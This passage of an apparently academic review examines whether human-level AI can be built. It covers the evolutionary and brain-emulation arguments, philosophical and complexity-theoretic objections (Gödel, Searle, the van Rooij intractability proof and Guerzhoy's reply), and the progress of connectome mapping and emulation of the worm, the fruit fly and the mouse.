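The argument from evolutionary algorithms appears to avoid this difficulty, because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence or have a brilliant idea. If a computer did as much selecting as natural selection did in our past, the result should be comparable, provided that evolution didn't produce intelligence by luck. The argument therefore needs the premise that evolution was non-hard, since rerunning a lucky process with the same resources would usually fail.

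The argument then depends on computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward simulation of all the relevant nervous systems would be out of reach even after another century of rapid progress in hardware. They expect that engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection did not do, but they can't say by how much. They think that without such an estimate, supporters have to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, whose premises are easier to support by intuition.

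This also weakens the claim that the method needs no cleverness. If a plain rerun of evolution takes too much computation, people have to find a much more efficient search, and designing one takes insight into which tests and environments favour intelligence. The argument then relies again on confidence in engineers, though for a narrower task, so Shulman and Bostrom's warning about circularity applies here too, at least in part.

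### Hard and non-hard evolution

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios to show why the premise shared by the two arguments matters. In **Non-hard Intelligence**, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In **Hard Intelligence**, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to human-level performance. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, and does so on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

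The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if every atom were a planet with life, Hard Intelligence would make it almost certain that none of them had produced a human-level mind. If the scenario is true, we probably exist because the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Some cosmologists take seriously theories on which it is infinite, so Shulman and Bostrom can't dismiss the scenario just because it makes human-level intelligence so improbable on any one planet.

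The scenarios are extremes, and the truth could lie in between. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, a faithful rerun of Earth's evolution would need about a thousand attempts on average, which adds three orders of magnitude to the computation required. If the figure is one in a million, it adds six. These increases are large, but more efficient methods might offset them. Hard Intelligence adds a thousand orders of magnitude, and no proposed improvement in computers or search methods comes close to offsetting that.

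The reason intelligence is rare also matters. If asteroids usually wipe out large animals before they become intelligent, intelligence would be hard to evolve, but this obstacle would not affect engineers building AI. The evolutionary argument is much weaker if evolving the brain's design itself took luck, because engineers would then have to make the same improbable discovery or find a different design.

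Intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet whose history we know in detail, but this doesn't rule out Hard Intelligence. When something works the first time we look, we normally infer that it works often. That inference is unreliable here because we didn't choose Earth at random from the planets with life, and we would find intelligence in our own past whether or not Hard Intelligence is true. Whether our existence still favours Non-hard Intelligence depends on disputed rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists. Moravec's observation that intelligence appeared in several separate lineages avoids at least part of this problem, because people could have evolved even if octopuses had not become intelligent.

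## The case that machines cannot match the brain

If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, engineers would have a harder job but might still succeed. Other critics think there is an obstacle in principle, which no amount of effort or luck would remove. Such objections differ in what they would rule out. A proof that no computer can do what a brain does, for example, would rule out emulating a brain in software, but engineers might still be able to build an artificial brain that is not a computer.

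### Minds that no algorithm can match

The best-known objection comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never derives a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that can do basic arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, it can't prove the statement, so the statement is true.

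In 1961 Lucas applied this result to minds. Any computer that proves theorems by following a program is equivalent to some formal system. A mathematician can construct that system's Gödel statement and see that it is true, although the computer can never prove it. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Adding the missing statement as an axiom doesn't help, because that creates a new formal system with its own Gödel statement. Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) uses both men's arguments against the view that mental processes are computations.

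The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true, because she would have to know that F is consistent. She may know this for a simple system, but a system that could generate everything she would ever accept as proven would be too complicated for her to check. It might not even be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. She can be sure that the statement is true if F is consistent, but a computer can prove that too.

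In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or both. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) presents a related theorem that doesn't require human reasoners to be infallible, which it treats as an unsupported assumption.

Even if the argument succeeds, it might not rule out human-level AI as Chalmers defines it. The average person has never recognised the truth of a Gödel statement, so a machine could lack this ability and still match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Penrose would answer that the same kind of insight underlies ordinary understanding, but Gödel's theorem doesn't establish that further claim.

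The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued along similar lines in his commentary on Chalmers. He distinguished systems limited to what a Turing machine can compute from "super-Turing" systems, which can go beyond it. His main argument was that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series of ordinary AI systems designing their successors could never reach superintelligence. He also argued that AI can't reach human level, because human minds are super-Turing and AI is not.

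Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class in this way. If people are Turing-level systems, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing in Bringsjord's argument shows that people are near the top of that range. He also saw little reason to think that human minds are super-Turing. If they are, natural processes must make them so, and engineers might be able to use the same processes. Even a Turing-level AI might be able to assemble a super-Turing machine, because the limits in the theory of computation apply to what a system can compute from its own resources and digital inputs, not to what it can build by manipulating physical objects.

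Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that if the brain uses special processes, engineers could use them too. This answers the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it gives up much of the support for the emulation argument. If computers can't simulate those processes, his appeal to microphysics no longer works, and someone would have to identify the processes and learn to build with them, for which there is no timetable.

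If the brain relied on a noncomputable process, an evolutionary algorithm running on an ordinary computer couldn't discover it, so that version of the evolutionary argument would fail. The argument from problem difficulty would survive, because natural selection would have found and used the process without understanding it, and engineers might do the same.

Cartesian dualism is a harder objection to answer because it holds that something nonphysical partly controls behaviour. Chalmers says engineers might still be able to emulate or create the nonphysical part, but he concedes that this isn't obvious and that if they can't, human-level AI may be impossible. Both arguments would then fail, because a brain emulation would leave out part of what controls behaviour, and evolution would not have produced intelligence by mechanical means alone. But if a nonphysical mind moved the body, some neurons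 should fire in ways that their physical surroundings don't explain, and neuroscientists have found no such neurons.

### Behaviour without a mind

Searle's objection applies even if a computer behaves exactly like a person. In 1980 he imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's. The person in the room still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules does only what the person does, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

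Searle also considered a program that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker, which is close to whole brain emulation. The person in the room opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes whose connections correspond to the synapses in the speaker's brain. The correct answer comes out, but neither the person nor the pipes seem to understand Chinese. Searle thought that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, and that simulating a brain does not reproduce those powers, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. He did not deny that an artificial system with the right causal powers could think.

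In 1981, Block argued against the idea that intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible point in every conversation up to a certain length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up each reply. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store, but it seems obvious that it wouldn't be intelligent.

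Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, which avoids both objections without refuting them. He argues that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they have minds. But human-level AI in his sense might understand nothing.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers directly disagrees with Searle, holding that a system that duplicates our internal computational structure as well as our outputs will also duplicate the important internal aspects of a mind. Someone can accept this and still agree with Block, because the lookup machine has a person's outputs but none of a brain's internal dynamics, whereas an emulation has both. Chalmers and Searle disagree about whether the dynamics are enough or the biological material also matters. Testing an emulation's behaviour couldn't settle this, since both predict the same behaviour.

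The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another commentator, worried instead that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a conclusion based on it would still matter.

The objection is stronger if consciousness affects behaviour. According to Awret (2012), *Introduction*, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thinks consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. If a system needs consciousness to behave wisely, an emulation without it should behave differently from a person, and Chalmers's behavioural measure no longer answers the objection. But an emulation that reproduces everything physical that affects behaviour can behave differently only if something nonphysical also affects behaviour. Greenfield's point therefore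 threatens the emulation argument only if dualism is true or the emulation omits some relevant part of the brain. Unless one of these conditions holds, the objection that machines would lack minds defeats neither the emulation argument nor the evolutionary one.

### Understanding, bodies and culture

Dreyfus began criticising AI when most researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He argued that much of human skill doesn't rely on such rules. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of rules about when to brake, and would struggle to write a complete one. Dreyfus also thought that people know what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies and live in a shared world, which no set of rules could fully describe.

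As Chalmers points out, the brain could be a mechanical system without following symbolic rules. It may rely on subsymbolic processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units where no single unit stands for a rule or concept. Engineers can build such networks, and today's leading AI systems are examples. A brain emulation would be another, because its makers would model neurons and synapses and wouldn't have to write down any rules for driving. Dreyfus's criticism therefore counts against writing an intelligent program from scratch, but not against the evolutionary or emulation arguments.

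Three commentators on Chalmers named things they feared AI would lack. Greenfield emphasised understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasised the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. They all suggested that intelligence is more than information processing. Chalmers answered that his arguments don't assume otherwise. The same arguments work if intelligence is defined as understanding, since brains understand things and evolution produced them. If bodies and culture are essential, engineers can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain.

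Heylighen expected an AI in a virtual world to have greatly reduced abilities. According to Awret, he also held that nobody could successfully simulate human senses, which hundreds of millions of years of evolution have refined. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't rule out human-level AI in principle. Blind and deaf people are intelligent, so human-level intelligence doesn't require every human sense. An AI could also use cameras and microphones in the real world, so it wouldn't need a simulated one.

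Culture complicates the evolutionary argument more than the emulation argument. An accurate emulation of an adult would start with language and schooling, whereas natural selection produced only the capacity to learn such things. A Stone Age newborn probably had much the same brain as a newborn today, but people can now do calculus because they inherited the work of earlier generations. Someone who reran evolution on a computer might therefore get a creature that still needed a long education, and perhaps a society to provide it. This would add work to the project but wouldn't make it impossible. AI systems can already learn from human writing, so an artificial creature wouldn't necessarily have to invent its own culture.

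### Too complex to model or repeat

Plotnitsky's doubts about complexity apply to both the evolutionary and emulation arguments. He also denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. If he is right, Chalmers loses one of his two reasons for expecting an emulation. Chalmers replied by citing a timescale of three centuries. He also cited a timescale of centuries in his reply to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who argued that existing systems showed human-level AI to be far off.

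Chalmers conceded, in discussing the evolutionary argument, that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve much more complexity than the brain they produced. He took some encouragement from the first few decades of artificial evolution, but the problems researchers had solved with it are far simpler than designing a mind.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, that the obstacle to human-level AI is mathematical, so more time would not remove it. They say human intelligence is a capability of the nervous system, which is a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. In their view, brain activity, unlike a planet's rotation, keeps changing the conditions that govern it and never settles into a stable pattern that a sample of data could represent.

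The best reply is that modelling a system is different from predicting it. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year, and never will, but their models can generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, an emulation need not do exactly what the original brain would have done. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that small errors in a model may stop it from behaving like a brain at all. Living brains are some evidence against this, since people can still think when they are feverish or drunk, and despite losing neurons every day.

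If modelling the nervous system were impossible, the emulation argument would fail to show that software could match the brain. Landgrebe and Smith's objection is weaker against the evolutionary argument, because an engineer who evolves an intelligent program doesn't need a mathematical model of the human brain. The critics would also have to show that no system simple enough to run on a computer could be as intelligent as a person.

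Another complexity objection concerns explanation. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that even if everything is physical, explaining higher-level phenomena in terms of lower-level ones may be impossible in principle under certain conditions. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, extends this work to the search for reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour, which neuroscientists have pursued with limited success for nearly two centuries.

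These barriers matter less for emulation. A computer can quickly scramble a message with a secret key, but someone who sees only the scrambled text may never recover the key. Working out from recordings how a brain produces behaviour may be like recovering the key. Running an emulation is like scrambling the message, because the computer applies local rules to each neuron and nobody has to explain the result. The barriers could still make it difficult to decide which details an emulation should include, or to improve one once it works.

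### The intractability theorem

The most precise objection is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so human-level AI is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that creating it is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever supply them. For example, a method that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps on a problem of size n needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, while a method that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

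Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and she can draw as many as she likes from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

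Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>s</sub> is the set people might display in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The term ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in a given situation. A random choice would be right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n<sup>2</sup>, the program has to be right 1.01% of the time.

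van Rooij and colleagues make the engineer's job easy in other ways too. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She needs to succeed only with some non-negligible probability, and a suitable program definitely exists. Because real engineers have none of these advantages, the proof is supposed to give a lower bound on the difficulty they face.

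The proof links AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. This problem involves pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some fast program of limited length predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The argument then runs as follows:

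1. Suppose that a fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its data to the method, treating x as the situation and y as the human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh data, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will probably find a program that beats guessing. If none exists, it can't.
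5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human-like until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the claim to substantial parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building the parts separately, because a tractable way of building and combining the parts would be a tractable way of building the whole.

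Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the second step. The engineer's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the explanation but for almost any distribution in the proof. If the method has to learn from almost any distribution, the theorem shows that some patterns a fast program could produce are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of those patterns.

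He illustrates the error with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" would leave the mathematics unchanged, and the proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would "prove" that no computer could learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

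The very low bar that van Rooij and colleagues set for the engineer points to the same error. A program that always did nothing would probably clear it by beating a random choice from all possible behaviours, because doing nothing is a human-like response to many situations. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, even that program should be infeasible to find.

The proof restricts D to distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows data unlike anything people produce, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result looks random. A defender of the proof might say that a person could compute a hash with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes such cases. But the training data could then include the person's intermediate steps or the function's code, which would make learning much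 easier. To defend the proof this way, someone would have to show that the unlearnable cases matter.

Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to natural images. A method with the right biases might learn human behaviour efficiently even though it would fail on arbitrary data. Children seem to learn language this way, from a few years of examples. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, adds that a learner can cope with data from a very complex source by building a simpler model that it can compute and using probability to handle the rest.

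Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. His criticism seems to refute the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved human-level AI infeasible. A later proof might succeed, but it would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an earlier objection that also relied on intractability. He argued that thinking like a person requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. This problem is intractable in general. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly. If people get by with shortcuts, a machine presumably could too.

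Even a corrected version of the theorem wouldn't affect the emulation argument. Dr. Ingenia has only examples of behaviour, whereas someone emulating a brain can also look inside it. The theorem is about how hard it is to find a program that fits the behaviour, and a scan of a brain would supply much of the program directly.

The evolutionary argument is more vulnerable, because evolution also had to search. If the search for a system with human-level abilities is intractable, it is puzzling that natural selection succeeded. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks that people are purely physical and that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language must believe either that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or that P = NP. If P = NP, computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt this, but Guerzhoy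 finds it the easier of the two to believe.

His dilemma is probably too strict. Intractability describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Evolution had to produce brains of only one modest size, so we can't infer from a theorem about growth how unlikely they were. Evolution also didn't have to reproduce a given pattern of behaviour, as Dr. Ingenia does, because any creature that survived was enough. Critics who think producing intelligence is intractable still have to explain why it exists, and if they appeal to luck, they are back to arguing for Hard Intelligence.

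## Whether a human brain can be emulated in practice

Even if a computer could in principle match a brain, the emulation argument works only if people can build the emulation within centuries. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, so the evidence consists of how closely neuroscientists have modelled small nervous systems and what has kept them from doing better.

### From a living brain to a running model

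Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body. Recording has to come first, while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect single spikes to the millisecond, but a probe picks up only the neurons near it. Calcium imaging covers more cells. Researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires, and film the brain through a microscope. The glow changes slowly and films typically have one to thirty frames a second, so individual spikes often blur together. A newer method, voltage imaging, is fast enough to catch spikes but covers fewer cells for shorter periods. Researchers can also use optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light, to switch on a chosen neuron and watch which others respond. This shows which neurons affect which, whereas a film shows only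 that they were active together.

Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people then check the tracing for mistakes, a step called proofreading. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, passes through 50,000 sections per millimetre of its length if each section is 20 nanometres thick, and a single error can attach it to the wrong cell.

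Modellers then turn the map into equations. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + R I(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, V<sub>rest</sub> is its voltage at rest, I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's resistance, and τ measures how slowly a disturbance fades. Whenever V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to its neighbours and V drops back. This is a level 4 model in Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme. Level 5 models divide each neuron into compartments.

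A wiring map of an animal's brain lists the connections between neurons, but modellers have to work out the strength and speed of each one from recordings, or guess. They check the model against recordings they didn't use to fit it. Ideally, they also put it in a simulated body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

### What has improved since 2008

All three capabilities have advanced a long way since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, on the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected:

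| Measure | About 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand |
| Neurons recorded at once by calcium imaging | A few thousand | About a million |
| Neurons recorded at once by voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |
| Species with a complete connectome | Roundworm | Roundworm and fruit fly |

The million neurons were in the outer layers of a mouse's brain and made up about 1% of it. The researchers filmed them only twice a second, which is far too slow to see spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording has improved about a hundredfold overall, taking into account both speed and the number of neurons.

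Mapping has also become much cheaper. The first roundworm connectome, which took 15 years and appeared in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. Much of the saving comes from software that traces neurons automatically. In a 2018 pilot, reconstructing a fruit fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work on average. The later project that mapped the whole fly brain needed about 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron.

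A very large gap remains because brains differ so much in size. The table assumes images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction.

| Animal | Neurons | Image data | Largest map that shows individual synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 4–12 terabytes | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 80 terabytes | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million terabytes | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain |
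| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | 1 mm³, or less than a millionth of the brain |

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running continuously, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the same microscopes would need nearly 10,000 years. Finishing in a decade would take almost 20,000 microscopes, each costing between $500,000 and $10 million. Proofreading would be a worse problem at today's speeds. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample and had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when they released the data. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million person-years.

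These figures rule out mapping a human connectome with present methods, but not with better ones. Preserved tissue does not decay, so imaging can take as long as necessary. Expansion microscopy, a promising alternative, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses. In 2025 a team used it to expand a speck of mouse cortex about sixteenfold. They imaged the tissue at less than a tenth of the speed of the best electron microscopes, but with a fairly cheap standard microscope.

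### The roundworm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans* for forty years, and a laptop can easily simulate its roughly 300 neurons. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that emulation requires more than a connectome.

The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011 as an open project to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its movements. The simulated worm can crawl in a basic way. But in the version its developers described in 2018, signals went from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the worm couldn't react to touch or smell.

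BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, closed this loop. It contains detailed models of 136 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, in a body with 96 muscles. Its developers compared five of the model neurons with electrical measurements from real ones and extended the results to similar cells. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so they used an optimisation procedure to find strengths that reproduced the activity patterns in calcium recordings. The simulated worm zigzags towards food as a real worm does, but does little else. It loses its forward motion if the synapses are removed. More than half of the worm's neurons are missing, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift between cells, of which the worm has over 300 kinds.

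That omission probably matters. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, partly because neurons release chemicals outside synapses. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much this affects behaviour.

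Another group left out the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best of them could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated that predicting it for two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Critics of emulation can fairly point out that researchers have had a complete wiring map of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still have not emulated it. For most of that time, however, they lacked the tools to measure its neurons in action, and its squirming still makes recording difficult. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to communicate through graded voltages rather than spikes, and it depends unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses. The activity of a brain more like ours might be easier to predict from its wiring.

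### The fruit fly

Work on the fruit fly offers some evidence that brain emulation is possible in practice. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, and the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours depends on the chemical it releases, which software had already estimated. The team had to choose only the effect of a single synapse, which they set so that activating the fly's sugar sensors strongly drove a neuron that extends the proboscis.

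They then simulated the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae, and compared the results with experiments that recorded, silenced or activated neurons in real flies. The model's predictions were right in 91% of 164 cases. The model has only one adjustable number, which is too few to fit 164 results, so the wiring must carry most of the relevant information. This is the best evidence so far that a coarse model can capture what a brain does.

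This evidence covers a small part of what the fly does, though. The tests concentrated on two circuits that biologists already understood well. The simulated neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also cannot learn, and it leaves out the effects of hunger and mating.

A wiring map is sometimes not enough to simulate a circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues built a related model of part of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons, but the map didn't determine the strengths of the synapses or the properties of each cell type. They found these by training the network to detect motion in video clips. After training, the simulated cells responded to motion much as real ones do, and this match depended strongly on using the correct wiring.

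In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards a piece of banana, grooming itself and then eating. The company said that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*), and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

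The team had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in the model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals out of the brain, and turns it into commands such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies convert these commands into leg movements. The team chose some of the links between neurons and commands by hand. They call the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.

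Critics quickly objected to the word "uploaded". In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and the simulation has none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the body to groom when it meets dust, feed when it meets sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, says that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a capable body.

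The critics are right that the video is hardly evidence of emulation. Eon Systems could have scrambled the wiring as a control to see whether the simulated fly still reached its banana, but it describes no such test. The criticism doesn't apply to Shiu's earlier results, which came from comparing the brain model directly with living flies. However, Shiu is a member of the start-up's team and a co-author of the 2025 report that many of the figures here come from.

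### Mice and people

No one has mapped the complete connectome of any mammal. The most ambitious dataset comes from the MICrONS consortium, which recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over almost 20 hours, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the axons.

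Modellers of mammalian brains have had to invent most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons by placing cells at realistic densities, connecting them where their branches came close, and then pruning the connections to a realistic number. The model's activity resembled that of living tissue. But very different settings of synapses and ion channels can produce similar activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model works the way the tissue does.

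A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute for Brain Science fared somewhat better. Billeh and colleagues adjusted about 52,000 detailed simulated neurons until they fired at realistic rates, and then predicted some features of the circuit that other researchers later confirmed. Another group found that the flow of electric current through the model's layers didn't match recordings until they changed the strengths of connections and added feedback from other brain areas.

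Researchers have already run simulations on the scale of the human brain. One team simulated 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, and another simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues class such work as feasibility tests. In the cerebellum model, for instance, statistical rules determine which neurons connect. A network built this way can reproduce a reflex or a plausible firing rate, but it has none of the particular connections that let a person speak or do arithmetic.

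### What a connectome leaves open

Modellers could fill in much of what a brain map lacks if they could record every neuron in the same brain. No method has captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have come closest in larval zebrafish, which are transparent, filming about 80% of the brain at roughly one frame per second.

In a mouse brain, light scattering prevents optical recording of neurons deeper than about 1.5 millimetres, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at a useful speed. In people, researchers rely mostly on electrodes that doctors insert for medical reasons. In one study of eight surgical patients, researchers recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

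The alternative is to infer what a neuron does from its structure. Researchers would study small animals in which they can measure both structure and activity, learn the rules that relate the two, and apply those rules to a map of a mammal's brain. One group has recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish and is mapping the same fish's connectome. Those data would be a good place to start. Laboratories can also measure human neurons in living tissue removed during surgery. It is an open question whether rules learned from a fish would hold in the human cortex, and the emulation argument depends heavily on the answer.

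Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry, including few of the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds. Expansion microscopy can label some of these molecules in the same tissue, and laboratories have labelled more than twenty proteins in one mouse sample. Such labelling helps only if the properties that electron microscopes miss depend on a manageable number of molecules.

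Learning raises a further problem because a connectome records the brain's connections at a single moment. Synapses change within minutes, and neurons grow new branches over days or weeks. An emulation with fixed synapses might talk sensibly for a while, but it couldn't remember the conversation a week later. Building a human-level AI this way would therefore require knowing the rules by which synapses change as well as the connectome.

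Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether an emulation has succeeded. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained a neural network that accurately predicted how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to new videos, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it doesn't have the cortex's wiring. The Carboncopies Foundation wants tests of internal activity, such as whether a digital fly has the internal compass of a real one, but acknowledges that there is no agreed list of such tests. An emulation that failed them could still count as human-level AI if it had human-level abilities.

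### How much computing power a human brain needs

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, without necessarily copying how the brain does them. One of his methods starts from the 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in a brain. If a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. After comparing several methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed.

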